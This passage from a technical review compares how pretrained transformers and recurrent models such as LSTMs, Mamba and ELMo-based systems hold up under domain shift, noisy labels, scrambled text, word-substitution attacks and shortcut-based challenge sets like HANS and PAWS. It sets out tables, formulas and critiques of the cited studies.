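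Tweets are still difficult for the older encoders. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), BERT trained on IMDB had an F1 score of 91.3 on IMDB and almost the same on Amazon reviews, but 84.1 on hotel reviews and 69.0 on tweets. RoBERTa started higher, at 93.3, and fell further, to 62.2 on tweets. These scores are averages over eight runs, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. RoBERTa's larger drop is evidence against the idea that its more varied pretraining text makes it steadier everywhere. Tweets are also harder to classify than film reviews, since RoBERTa scored only 85.6 on them even after training on tweets. But training on film reviews instead of tweets still accounts for about 23 of the 31 points it lost.

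Classifiers also perform worse when they move from one social network to another. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports on classifiers trained on Reddit comments to recognise moral language about fairness. On tweets, BERT's F1 score fell from 0.51 to 0.36 and DistilBERT's from 0.50 to 0.34, so DistilBERT lost only slightly more than BERT.

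The problem extends to newer tasks. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that was trained on nine domains and tested on a tenth. In all ten rounds, it did much worse on the new domain than on familiar ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits large-scale pretraining with a general improvement over earlier architectures, but lists long inputs and conversations with many turns among the shifts that still cause trouble for language models. None of these recent results includes an LSTM, so they show that pretrained models still have trouble with such shifts, but not how they compare with recurrent models.

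### Wrong labels in the training data

One paper appears to reverse the ranking, but it tested a different kind of robustness. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, trained ten models of the same kinds on SST-2 and IMDB with some of the labels flipped at random, and concluded that LSTMs are more robust than transformers. They did not change the test sentences, so the experiment measures how well a model learns from mislabeled data.

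The result is shaky even as a finding about bad data. In the summary, the best transformer score falls from 94.25% to 80.39% when 30% of the labels are wrong, and the best LSTM score falls from 86.25% to 82.93%. The 94.25% is from RoBERTa-large and the 80.39% is from the standard BERT, so no single model had that drop. The appendix also has two tables of results for each model, and their results don't match.

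| Model | No wrong labels | 30% wrong, first table | 30% wrong, second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec | 86.25 | 82.93 | 82.93 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 85.91 | 81.67 | 81.27 |
| BERT | 91.36 | 80.39 | 80.39 |
| BERT-large | 93.65 | 87.97 | 72.47 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.85 | 88.65 | 69.75 |

(The first column comes from the first table. The second table's figures for it differ by less than a point.) BERT-large and RoBERTa-large remain well ahead of both LSTMs in the first table but fall far behind them in the second. The first table's caption describes its figures as maximum accuracies, which may explain some of the difference. The LSTMs lose the fewest points of the five models in both tables.

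The measure of robustness also favours weak models. It divides the change in the share of wrong labels by the change in accuracy, so a model whose accuracy hardly changes gets a very high score, however low that accuracy is. In the first table, a network that averages word2vec vectors went from 80.76% to 80.53%, which gives $30/0.23\approx130$. RoBERTa-large gets $30/6.2\approx5$, despite being 8 points more accurate on the noisy data. When half the labels in a two-label task are wrong, they carry no information, so every model ends up near 50% and the one that started out most accurate loses the most accuracy.

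Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion on a different task, which was to find names in news stories. With 30% of the labels wrong, BERT's score fell by only 0.9% if training stopped in time. BERT learned the general patterns first, changed little over the next several passes through the data, and only then began to memorise the wrong labels. RoBERTa was even more resistant. A BERT with random starting weights had no such plateau, so Tänzer and colleagues attribute this resistance mostly to pretraining.

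They also counted the training examples that BERT and a BiLSTM each got right at some point and later got wrong. On the news stories, this happened to 78% of the examples the BiLSTM had learned and 3% of those BERT had learned.

Both papers used random errors, which are easier for models to resist than annotators' real mistakes. *NoiseBench* (2024) found that models memorise real labelling errors almost immediately but take longer to memorise simulated ones, probably because real mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn.

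## Pretraining or architecture: experiments that separate the two

Tänzer and colleagues could credit pretraining for BERT's resistance to wrong labels because they also trained a BERT from random weights. Most studies of altered sentences have no such control. They compare a pretrained transformer with an LSTM trained from scratch, so the two models differ in both architecture and pretraining.

A full comparison needs four models: a recurrent network and a transformer, each with and without pretraining. Let $R_0$ and $T_0$ be the scores of the recurrent network and the transformer on an altered test when neither has pretraining, and $R_P$ and $T_P$ their scores when both have it. The gap that most studies report is

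$$T_P-R_0=(T_0-R_0)+(T_P-T_0)=(R_P-R_0)+(T_P-R_P).$$

The effect of the transformer design is $T_0-R_0$ without pretraining and $T_P-R_P$ with it. These effects can be very different, for example if pretraining helps a transformer more than it helps an LSTM.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table collects results from earlier sections that cover at least three of the four combinations. It shows attack results as the share of reviews on which the attack failed, so higher is better.

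| Study | Measure | Recurrent, from scratch | Transformer, from scratch | Recurrent, pretrained | Transformer, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Malfa and Kwiatkowska | Accuracy on negation templates | 47.7 | 47.9 | – | 79.3 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Withstood a synonym | 73 | 85 | – | 94 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Withstood any replacement of the most influential word | 21 | 47 | – | 48 |
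| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy on HANS | 49.9 | – | 50.1 | 62.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy with one word replaced | 78.5 | – | 83.2 | 95.5 |
| Taware and colleagues | Changed answer on shuffled questions | 5.8 | – | 28.8 | 33.5 |

No row has all four. Pretrained recurrent models are the rarest, and the two in the table are quite different. Taware and colleagues fine-tuned ULMFiT, a pretrained LSTM, much as one fine-tunes BERT. Zhou and colleagues only fed ELMo's vectors into an ESIM that otherwise learned from scratch, so their figures may understate what a fully fine-tuned LSTM could do. (ELMo also lost less than BERT when letters changed, but it reads characters.)

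The transformers without pretraining are small. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used models with about 40,000 parameters, and Hsieh and colleagues trained one with three layers, which they left out of the MNLI experiment because the model did very badly there.

Whether architecture or pretraining matters more depends on the test. On negation, pretraining adds 31 points and the transformer design adds none. Under the synonym attack, the design accounts for 12 points of the 21-point gap between the LSTM and BERT. When the attack could use any replacement word, the design accounts for 26 points of a 27-point gap.

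Higher accuracy doesn't explain the small transformer's resistance to attacks, since that model scored 87.3% on ordinary Yelp reviews, below the LSTM's 90.7% and BERT's 93.7%. But it was the easiest of the three to fool when the program replaced the word with the least attention. That attack succeeded on 32% of reviews against the small transformer, 16% against the LSTM and 11% against BERT.

Translation models offer another comparison without BERT-style pretraining, and the results conflict. Hsieh and colleagues put one common typo in each sentence. The LSTM's BLEU score fell 46%, from 25.10 to 13.44, and the transformer's fell 25%, from 34.90 to 26.02. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes attacks on LSTM and transformer translators for three language pairs. Swapping letters lowered translation quality by 24 to 25 points on a 100-point scale for the word-based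 LSTMs and by 22 to 23 for the transformers. Replacing words with others that had similar vectors lowered it by 15 to 16 points for the LSTMs and by 19 to 21 for the transformers. So the transformer design doesn't generally protect a model against small changes.

Without pretraining, the transformer architecture does little to improve accuracy on unchanged test sentences when the dataset is small. In the sentiment experiments of *Double Perturbation*, an LSTM with GloVe vectors scored 81.7%, a three-layer transformer trained from scratch scored 82.1%, and BERT scored 92.7%.

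### Scrambling text at three scales

*Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a controlled comparison. It compared the pretrained RoBERTa with a network of the same architecture trained from random weights, and with BiLSTMs and convolutional networks also trained from scratch. All the models had between 100 and 130 million parameters, and most of those that took subword pieces as input used RoBERTa's vocabulary. This removes two of the usual differences, size and vocabulary, but the comparison still lacked a pretrained recurrent model.

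They trained each model five times on unaltered text from the GLUE tasks, then tested it on 49 scrambled versions of the test sentences. Their program rearranges words, subword pieces or single characters, in three ways:

- **Full shuffle** puts all the units in random order.
- **Phrase shuffle** cuts the text into runs of random length and shuffles the runs, so units within a run stay together.
- **Neighbour flip** swaps some units with the one that follows.

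To measure how far a text is scrambled as a whole, they average the distance that each character moves and divide it by the length of the text. If a text has $k$ characters and character $j$ moves from position $p(j)$ to $p'(j)$, the global disorder is

$$\text{IDC}=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lvert p'(j)-p(j)\rvert .$$

This measure is 0 for an unchanged text and about 0.5 for a reversed one. It is about 0.33 for a fully random order, because a character then moves a third of the text's length on average.

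Their measure of local order, chrF-2, compares the pairs of adjacent characters, including spaces, in the original and scrambled texts. Scrambling neither adds nor removes characters, so the score is roughly the share of adjacent pairs that scrambling leaves intact. Their examples all start from "The scholar is typesetting."

| Change | Result | Global disorder | Local order kept |
|---|---|---|---|
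| Words, full shuffle | scholar typesetting is The. | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Subword pieces, phrase shuffle | is typeThe schosetting lar. | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Characters, neighbour flip | heT cshlori sa typeesttnig. | 0.04 | 0.32 |

For the pretrained transformers, the BiLSTMs and the convolutional networks, scores correlated strongly with how much local order was preserved and only weakly with global disorder. For example, RoBERTa's GLUE score was about the same whether all the subword pieces were shuffled or one character in ten was flipped. Both changes preserve a similar amount of local order, but the shuffle moves characters much further.

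"Local order" here mostly measures whether the words are intact. Shuffling all the words in a sentence preserves about nine tenths of its character pairs, so the measure barely reflects word order. The result therefore means that these models depend on recognisable words and that GLUE often requires little more. Broken subword pieces don't fully explain the result, since models that take single characters as input showed nearly the same pattern. But a correlation doesn't measure how far each model's score falls, so these results can't be used to rank RoBERTa and the BiLSTM by robustness.

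### A transformer that ignores word order

By contrast, rearranging words or subword pieces had no effect on the scores of the transformer without pretraining. Measured by drop in score, it would be the most robust model in the study, but only because it treated each sentence as an unordered bag of words.

A transformer can do this because self-attention has no built-in sense of order. It gets the order from position vectors, which it adds to the word vectors:

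$$x_i=e_i+p_i,$$

where $e_i$ stands for the word and $p_i$ for its place in the sentence. If the position vectors contribute nothing, each word has the same query, key and value wherever it stands. Shuffling the sentence then only changes the order in which attention adds up the same terms. An LSTM computes each state from the previous one, so word order affects its output from the start of training, even if it later learns to make little use of it.

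Clouâtre and colleagues checked this by training transformers with all position vectors fixed at zero. Without pretraining, the change moved the GLUE score by only about 2% in either direction. The pretrained model did much better with its position vectors than without them. The researchers suspect that learning to use positions takes more data than one GLUE task provides. The transformer without pretraining did no better than chance on the three smallest GLUE datasets, which test grammar judgement, paraphrase recognition and inference.

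A model like this couldn't pass PAWS, where two sentences can have the same words but different meanings. So on tests that depend on word order, the transformer design is a disadvantage until the model has trained on enough data to learn about positions. Pretraining can supply that data, but DIIN, which used fixed word vectors, did nearly as well as BERT on PAWS when given suitable training examples.

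The experiment gives stronger evidence about $T_0-R_0$ than about $T_P-R_P$. Transformers may still gain more from pretraining than LSTMs of the same size would, and a pretrained BiLSTM in the same study could have tested that.

### The training objective and the tokenizer

Pretrained transformers with different designs can also be compared with one another. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, took eight encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and the encoder from T5, and measured how well the similarity of their sentence vectors matched people's ratings as more words were missing. They fitted each model's score with the curve

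$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)}=Ae^{-k\varepsilon}+(1-A),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with people's ratings, $\varepsilon$ is the share of words dropped and $k$ is the rate of decline.

At first, $k$ ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. Tao and colleagues then gave all eight models the same short extra training on 50,000 SNLI pairs, which teaches a model to place a sentence near one that follows from it and away from others. Afterwards, every $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57. With $k=1.5$ and $A=1$, a model keeps about 86% of its score when a tenth of the words are missing. So after this shared training, the differences in design had almost no effect on how much missing words lowered the models' scores.

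The extra training also taught the models to produce useful sentence vectors. Some of the initial spread may only reflect that the similarity of two BERT vectors means little before this training. All eight models are pretrained transformers, so an LSTM might have behaved differently.

The gaps between models stayed larger when characters changed, which Tao and colleagues attribute to the models' tokenizers. With a tenth of the units altered, one changed character affected 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one deleted word affected 1.0 to 1.7. Models with the same tokenizer resembled one another more than models with different ones. CANINE, a transformer that reads characters, kept 70% of its score when a tenth of the characters changed, while three models that read subwords kept 49% to 55%. All four had the same extra training and kept similar shares of their scores when words were missing.

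This helps explain why the typo results were mixed. BERT and a word-level LSTM also differ in their tokenizers, and for typos that difference may matter more than pretraining or self-attention.

### Opposite words with similar vectors

BERT's lead on the altered restaurant and laptop reviews was largest when opinions were reversed, for example when "tasty burgers" became "terrible burgers". This may be because methods such as GloVe give similar vectors to words with opposite meanings.

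These methods learn a word's vector from the words around it, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that the words closest to "small" in GloVe include "tiny" and "little", but also "large" and "big".

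Similar vectors still leave a network something to work with. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2c}$. Even at $c=0.8$, this is about 0.63. A simple classifier that scores a word by its product with a weight vector $w$ gives "good" and "bad" scores that differ by

$$w\cdot(v_{\text{good}}-v_{\text{bad}}),$$

so it can separate them if training turns $w$ in the right direction. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) confirms that word2vec, GloVe and especially fastText vectors do contain some information that distinguishes synonyms from antonyms.

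However, the network has to find this direction from the labelled examples. "Good" and "bad" probably appear often enough in a few thousand reviews, but "soggy" and "stale" may not. For a rare word, the network has to rely on words with similar vectors, some of which may have the opposite meaning. This fits Glockner and colleagues' finding that ESIM did well only on word pairs that had appeared in enough contradictions in training.

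Researchers can also repair the vectors directly. Counter-fitting uses a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, added information about contrasting words to the vectors, which then distinguished antonyms from synonyms with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give repaired vectors to an earlier model such as AttLSTM and check whether it handles reversed opinions better.

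Context-dependent vectors don't automatically capture whether a word is positive or negative in its context. BERT learns by predicting missing words, and "hot" and "cold" both fit the blank in "the water is ___". Its vector for "cold" in "cold beer" differs from the one in "cold soup", but nothing in that task requires the vectors to show that cold is good for beer and bad for soup. The weak results of HAABSA++, which used BERT without fine-tuning, are consistent with this explanation.

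### What BERT encodes about aspects and opinions

Xu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Pre-trained BERT for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, looked for information about opinions in BERT before any fine-tuning. They continued its pretraining on more than 20 gigabytes of Amazon and Yelp reviews, then examined its attention and word vectors on 150 laptop and 150 restaurant examples from SemEval.

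The standard BERT has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. Many followed general patterns, such as attending to the next word or spreading attention evenly over the sentence. Only two to four heads, all in the middle layers, connected an aspect with its opinion words or with context words, such as "has", that help identify the aspect.

They then plotted the vectors of the aspect words in two dimensions. Laptop aspects were clearly separate from restaurant aspects, and aspects with similar meanings, such as different kinds of software, were close together. Whether the reviewer liked the aspect made no visible difference. Positive and negative opinion words also lay in much the same regions, grouped by other parts of their meaning, such as speed for "fast". So BERT, too, places opposites near each other, even after training on gigabytes of reviews.

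Xu and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining task. To fill the blank in "The ___ is clear", BERT can use the fact that "clear" often describes screens. But its output layer has a single fixed vector for "screen", which is the same in praise and complaints. The positive sentiment of "clear" doesn't help BERT predict "screen", and BERT may have to remove that information to make the prediction.

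BERT's vectors for the aspects still contain some information about opinions. A simple classifier trained on them, with BERT's weights unchanged, identified positive and negative opinions with an F1 score of 83%. Many entries of the vectors were slightly correlated with sentiment, though no single entry stood out. A two-dimensional plot of vectors with 768 entries mainly shows the largest differences, so it can miss a weak signal spread across many entries.

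However, the 83% may not measure how well the classifier identifies opinions about particular aspects. In most SemEval sentences the reviewer has the same opinion of every aspect, so the classifier could score well by picking up the tone of the whole sentence, as BERT-Sent did. Ruling this out would require testing the classifier on sentences with mixed opinions.

Xu and colleagues conclude that pretraining prepares BERT well for finding aspects but poorly for judging opinions about them, and that a model may need many labelled examples to learn the latter. Yet the fine-tuned BERT did far better on reversed opinions than the earlier models, after training on the same few thousand reviews. Pretraining must therefore have made opinions easier to learn, even if they are hard to detect in the vectors before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues examined neither a fine-tuned BERT nor an LSTM, so their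 results don't show how pretraining helped.

### Grammar learned in pretraining

Another explanation is that BERT learns grammar during pretraining and uses it to identify which words belong together. The evidence that pretraining teaches grammar is strong, but recurrent models learn it too.

*BLiMP* (2019) tests language models on pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that LSTMs averaged 70.4% and transformers 71.9% after training on the same texts. When the training text left out the constructions that a given part of the test required, the LSTMs scored 66.7% and the transformers 68.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

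Other recent experiments also train the models on equal amounts of text. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs and transformers on 10 to 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear or read. Their test covers rules for which children seem to get little evidence, such as the rule that makes "the boy said the girl likes herself" correct and "the boy said the girl likes himself" incorrect. The models performed above chance after training on only 10 million words.

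*Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) compares a transformer with a model based on linear attention, a form of attention that can run as a recurrent network. With the smaller of two training sets, the best BLiMP scores were 66.9% for linear attention and 65.4% for the transformer. With the larger set, the best scores were 74.6% for linear attention and 72.8% for the transformer.

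A recurrent model can thus learn about as much grammar as a transformer from the same text. Most of the LSTMs that failed on altered sentences learned only from labelled examples, without such training. If grammar explains BERT's lead, that lead should come mostly from pretraining.

A model can know grammar without using it, though, as BERT's errors on HANS showed. Clouâtre and colleagues also cite work in which models pretrained on scrambled text did nearly as well on later tasks as models pretrained on normal text. On ordinary tests, at least, much of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from knowing which words often occur together. Testing models pretrained on scrambled text on HANS and the altered reviews would show how much grammar adds on those tests.

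### More words and more phrasings

Pretraining also exposes a model to far more words, phrases and misspellings than the labelled examples do. This explanation fits best where the altered sentences depend on knowledge of particular words. BERT scored 95.5% on Glockner and colleagues' test, which replaces a single word, and it handled real misspellings better than most artificial ones.

On the same test, ELMo's vectors closed about 28% of the gap between ESIM and BERT, which gives a rough idea of how much an LSTM can gain from such exposure. They made almost no difference on HANS, where the words are common and only their arrangement matters, as one would expect if ELMo mainly contributed knowledge of words. But BERT still beat ESIM by 12 points on HANS, so pretraining, or the way BERT uses it, must contribute something else.

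The amount of pretraining text alone is a poor predictor of robustness. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) measured how much the performance of several multilingual models dropped when the input contained real typing errors. The average drop was 2.27% for the mT5 models, 3.67% for Falcon and 4.27% for BLOOM. The paper attributes the differences mainly to the amount of training text, because mT5 was trained on the most. But Falcon and BLOOM were trained on more text than the BERT-like models tested and were less robust. The largest mT5 was also more robust than the smallest, which the amount of text can't explain if both were trained on the same text.

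Exposure is also hard to separate from the other two explanations, because the same pretraining supplies all three. An experiment could remove all sentences that contain certain words while holding the amount of text constant, then test the model on those words. The experiments with constructions missing from the training text already do something similar for grammar.

### Recurrent models pretrained at scale

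Recurrent networks have changed since ELMo. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba keep a running state, as an LSTM does, but update it with a simpler formula. In S4, it is

$$h_t=\tilde A h_{t-1}+\tilde B x_t,\qquad y_t=\tilde C h_t+\tilde D x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current word's vector, $y_t$ is the output and the four matrices are the same at every step. Because the update is linear, a computer can process a long text in parallel during training, which makes pretraining on billions of words practical. RWKV and xLSTM are other recurrent designs built for large-scale pretraining.

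Pretrained recurrent models can match transformers on unaltered text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) describes a comparison of xLSTM, RWKV-4, Mamba and the transformer Llama on 571 kinds of text and a range of tasks. The xLSTM models did best on most tasks at every size. This shows that recurrence doesn't prevent a model from benefiting from pretraining, but the comparison didn't test altered sentences.

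Few experiments test models on altered sentences, and most of those lack a matching transformer. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, an S4 classifier scored 88.1% on ordinary film reviews. With a defence added in training, it scored 49.4% under the PWWS word-substitution attack. A BiLSTM with the same defence scored 76.8% under that attack, so S4, the newer recurrent design, was easier to fool. Both models used fixed GloVe vectors and had no other pretraining, so this result should be grouped with those for the earlier models.

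*Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025) reports that a Mamba text classifier lost 19.8% accuracy on average when words were swapped or inserted. A copy with half of its weights removed lost 16.6%. The paper doesn't test a transformer on the same altered sentences, so we can't tell whether 19.8% is a large loss.

The best-matched comparison comes from Khadangi (2026), in *Going Deeper With Memories*. It includes a transformer and a recurrent "fast-weight" model, both with about 100 million parameters and the same training text. Both read raw bytes, so the tokenizer can't affect the comparison. The fast-weight model stores what it has read in a matrix,

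$$M_t=\gamma_t M_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top,$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are a key and a value for the current byte and $\gamma_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old matrix remains. The test is HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings for a short text. Guessing scores 25%.

| Change to the text | Transformer | Fast-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.81 | 29.95 |
| Characters deleted | 27.97 | 29.18 |
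| Characters repeated | 27.50 | 28.54 |
| Spaces between letters | 25.93 | 27.06 |
| All capitals | 28.79 | 29.89 |
| Random capitals | 27.38 | 28.58 |
| Mean of all six | 27.73 | 28.87 |

The fast-weight model scores higher in every row, but its lead is about the same with and without changes. Each model loses an average of 1.3 points across the five changes. Even on unaltered text, both score only four to five points above guessing, so they have little accuracy to lose, and a real difference in robustness would be hard to detect.

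Larger pairs with the same training data already exist, such as Mamba-2.8b and the transformer Pythia-2.8b, which also have the same number of parameters. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) compares how these two models respond to adversarial prompts. Fine-tuning both on MNLI and testing them on HANS would give a much better estimate of $T_P-R_P$ than ELMo or ULMFiT can.

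## Rare counterexamples in the fine-tuning data

Pretraining may also change how much a model learns from the labelled examples. The fine-tuning data contain a few examples in which a shortcut that usually works gives the wrong answer. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argue that BERT and RoBERTa do better on challenge sets such as HANS because pretrained models can learn from these few examples, while models trained from scratch can't.

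They call these minority examples. One pair in MNLI, which McCoy and colleagues quote, is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". The second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. A paraphrase counterexample looks like "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which have the same words but different meanings. (This pair is from PAWS, but the Quora training data contain a few of the same kind.)

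### What the shortcut costs in training

In the counts by McCoy and colleagues, the word-overlap shortcut is right on 2,158 MNLI pairs and wrong on 261. Suppose that a model follows it but also learns a separate rule for the 133 exceptions with a negation, and that this rule causes no new errors. Its accuracy on these pairs then rises from 89% to

$$\frac{2158+133}{2158+261}\approx 95\%,$$

and it still hasn't learned anything about word order.

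That leaves 128 errors in a training set of 392,702 pairs, or 0.03%. With batches of 32 pairs, one of the 128 appears about once every 96 batches. A model could get all 128 wrong with almost no effect on its training performance.

Tu and colleagues counted 727 counterexamples in MNLI, only 0.2% of the data. This is nearly three times as many as McCoy and colleagues found, perhaps because Tu and colleagues' program handled details such as punctuation differently. In the Quora data, they found 247 counterexamples among 364,000 pairs, or 0.07%.

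### With and without pretraining

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models and also trained a BERT from random weights. They trained each model for 20 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on ordinary held-out pairs. The scores are averages over five runs, except for ESIM's, which come from other papers.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
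| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, BERT without pretraining does no better than guessing, and neither does ESIM. The transformer design alone therefore gives no advantage here, and pretrained BERT's lead of nearly 13 points over the same network without pretraining comes from pretraining. One weakness of the comparison is that BERT without pretraining never became good at inference, scoring 10 points below ESIM on ordinary MNLI pairs.

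Pretraining showed no such benefit on PAWS, where the pretrained BERT scored 4.5 points lower than the BERT with random weights. All six models scored much closer to 31%, the score for always answering "paraphrase", than to 69%, the score for never answering "paraphrase".

### Slow learning of the exceptions

BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, well above the 53.8% that Tu and colleagues cite from earlier work. They attribute the difference to longer fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stopped rising after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. In 2025, Min and colleagues also found that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes significantly improved its HANS score.

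Tu and colleagues tracked BERT's accuracy on MNLI pairs that are not labelled "entailment" even though the first sentence contains at least 80% of the second sentence's words. BERT took more than 15 passes through the training data to fit the training pairs of this kind almost perfectly. On held-out pairs of this kind, its accuracy levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for held-out pairs in general.

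Researchers who stop training when ordinary accuracy stops rising may stop before the model has learned the exceptions. Some of BERT's poor results on HANS in earlier studies probably reflect stopping after the usual three or four passes through the training data. A small sample of challenge pairs can help researchers choose a better stopping point. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, found that 50 random HANS pairs were enough to tell which versions of a 13-billion-parameter model did well on the full set.

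### Removing the counterexamples

If pretrained models learn from the exceptions, removing those examples should lower their scores. Tu and colleagues ranked the MNLI pairs labelled "neutral" or "contradiction" by how many of the second sentence's words also appear in the first, removed pairs from the top of the ranking, and fine-tuned each model on the rest. Every model's HANS score fell significantly, while removing the same number of random pairs did no harm. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models trained from scratch. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others.

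But the removed 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, roughly 35 times the number of full counterexamples (727). Most of the removed pairs had only partial overlap, so the models evidently also learn from less clear-cut exceptions. The experiment supports the general explanation but doesn't show that BERT's lead depends on the 727 pairs alone.

The explanation also has to account for PAWS, since the Quora data contain counterexamples too. Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS needs more of them. They fine-tuned models on about 12,000 pairs from each challenge set. All the models soon reached 100% on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and HANS sentences 9.2, and accuracy on PAWS fell as sentences got longer and more complex. HANS also comes from only 30 templates, which makes it easier to learn.

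This makes the explanation harder to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on too few counterexamples. The learning curves help, since they measure separately how much training each test requires.

### Training on several datasets at once

Adding counterexamples requires knowing which shortcut to counter. Tu and colleagues instead tried multi-task training, in which one encoder learns from several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. They added SNLI, Quora and PAWS when the target was MNLI, and MNLI, SNLI and HANS when it was Quora.

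| Model and training | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS (Quora) | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one dataset | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| BERT, several | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa, one dataset | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| RoBERTa, several | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 | 57.7 |

Multi-task training raised BERT's HANS score by 5.7 points but didn't help RoBERTa, which may already have learned what it could from MNLI's counterexamples. Both models gained 9 to 10 points on the Quora version of PAWS. They still scored well below the 69% that a model would get by never answering "paraphrase", so some of the gain may just come from giving that answer less often.

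The added challenge sets aren't the main reason for the gains. Leaving HANS out of the mix lowered BERT's PAWS score by only 0.6 points, whereas leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Leaving out PAWS lowered the HANS score by 3.6 points, and leaving out the ordinary Quora pairs lowered it by 5.0.

Tu and colleagues tested the explanation most precisely in another experiment with multi-task training. When they removed just 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, or 0.06% of it, BERT's PAWS score fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%, as did removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI. They conclude that multi-task training works mainly by helping the model learn from counterexamples in the target dataset. It would be useful to know how BERT scores without the 228 pairs when trained on Quora alone. If its score falls below 36.1%, multi-task training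 still adds more than 2 points without those pairs.

Tu and colleagues used multi-task training only on pretrained models, so its benefit may depend on pretraining. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reports mostly modest gains from multi-task training in models without pretraining, on sentence-rewriting tasks.

Recent methods aim to make better use of the counterexamples already in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts automatically, then trains BERT alongside a second model that relies on them, which reduces the influence of pairs that the shortcuts already explain. BERT's HANS score rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, and its accuracy on misleading lexical overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, though this last figure varied widely between runs. The overall score is barely higher than the 62.5% that Tu and colleagues got from longer fine-tuning alone, although other training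 details may differ.

Generating new counterexamples automatically is also difficult. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a program that rewrites MNLI pairs in several ways to counter shortcuts. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites had complete word overlap and a second sentence that doesn't follow from the first, and the HANS score rose only from 59.0% to 62.3%.

### Which exceptions the data contain

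If models learn from exceptions, they should do best on the kinds of exception that are most common in training. The counts by McCoy and colleagues allow a rough check. Their lexical overlap count includes the subsequence cases, which include the constituent cases, so subtraction gives three separate groups that match those in HANS. The last column shows the mean accuracy of their 100 copies of BERT on HANS pairs where the shortcut is wrong.

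| Type of pair | MNLI pairs, shortcut right | MNLI pairs, shortcut wrong | BERT on HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap only | 884 | 189 | 28 |
| Subsequence, not a constituent | 270 | 14 | 5 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 13 |

BERT's accuracy is higher for groups with more counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. This pattern is weaker without the negation cases, most of which probably belong to the first group. If all 133 do, that group has only 56 other counterexamples, about as many as the constituent group. Subsequences still have by far the fewest, and BERT does worst on them.

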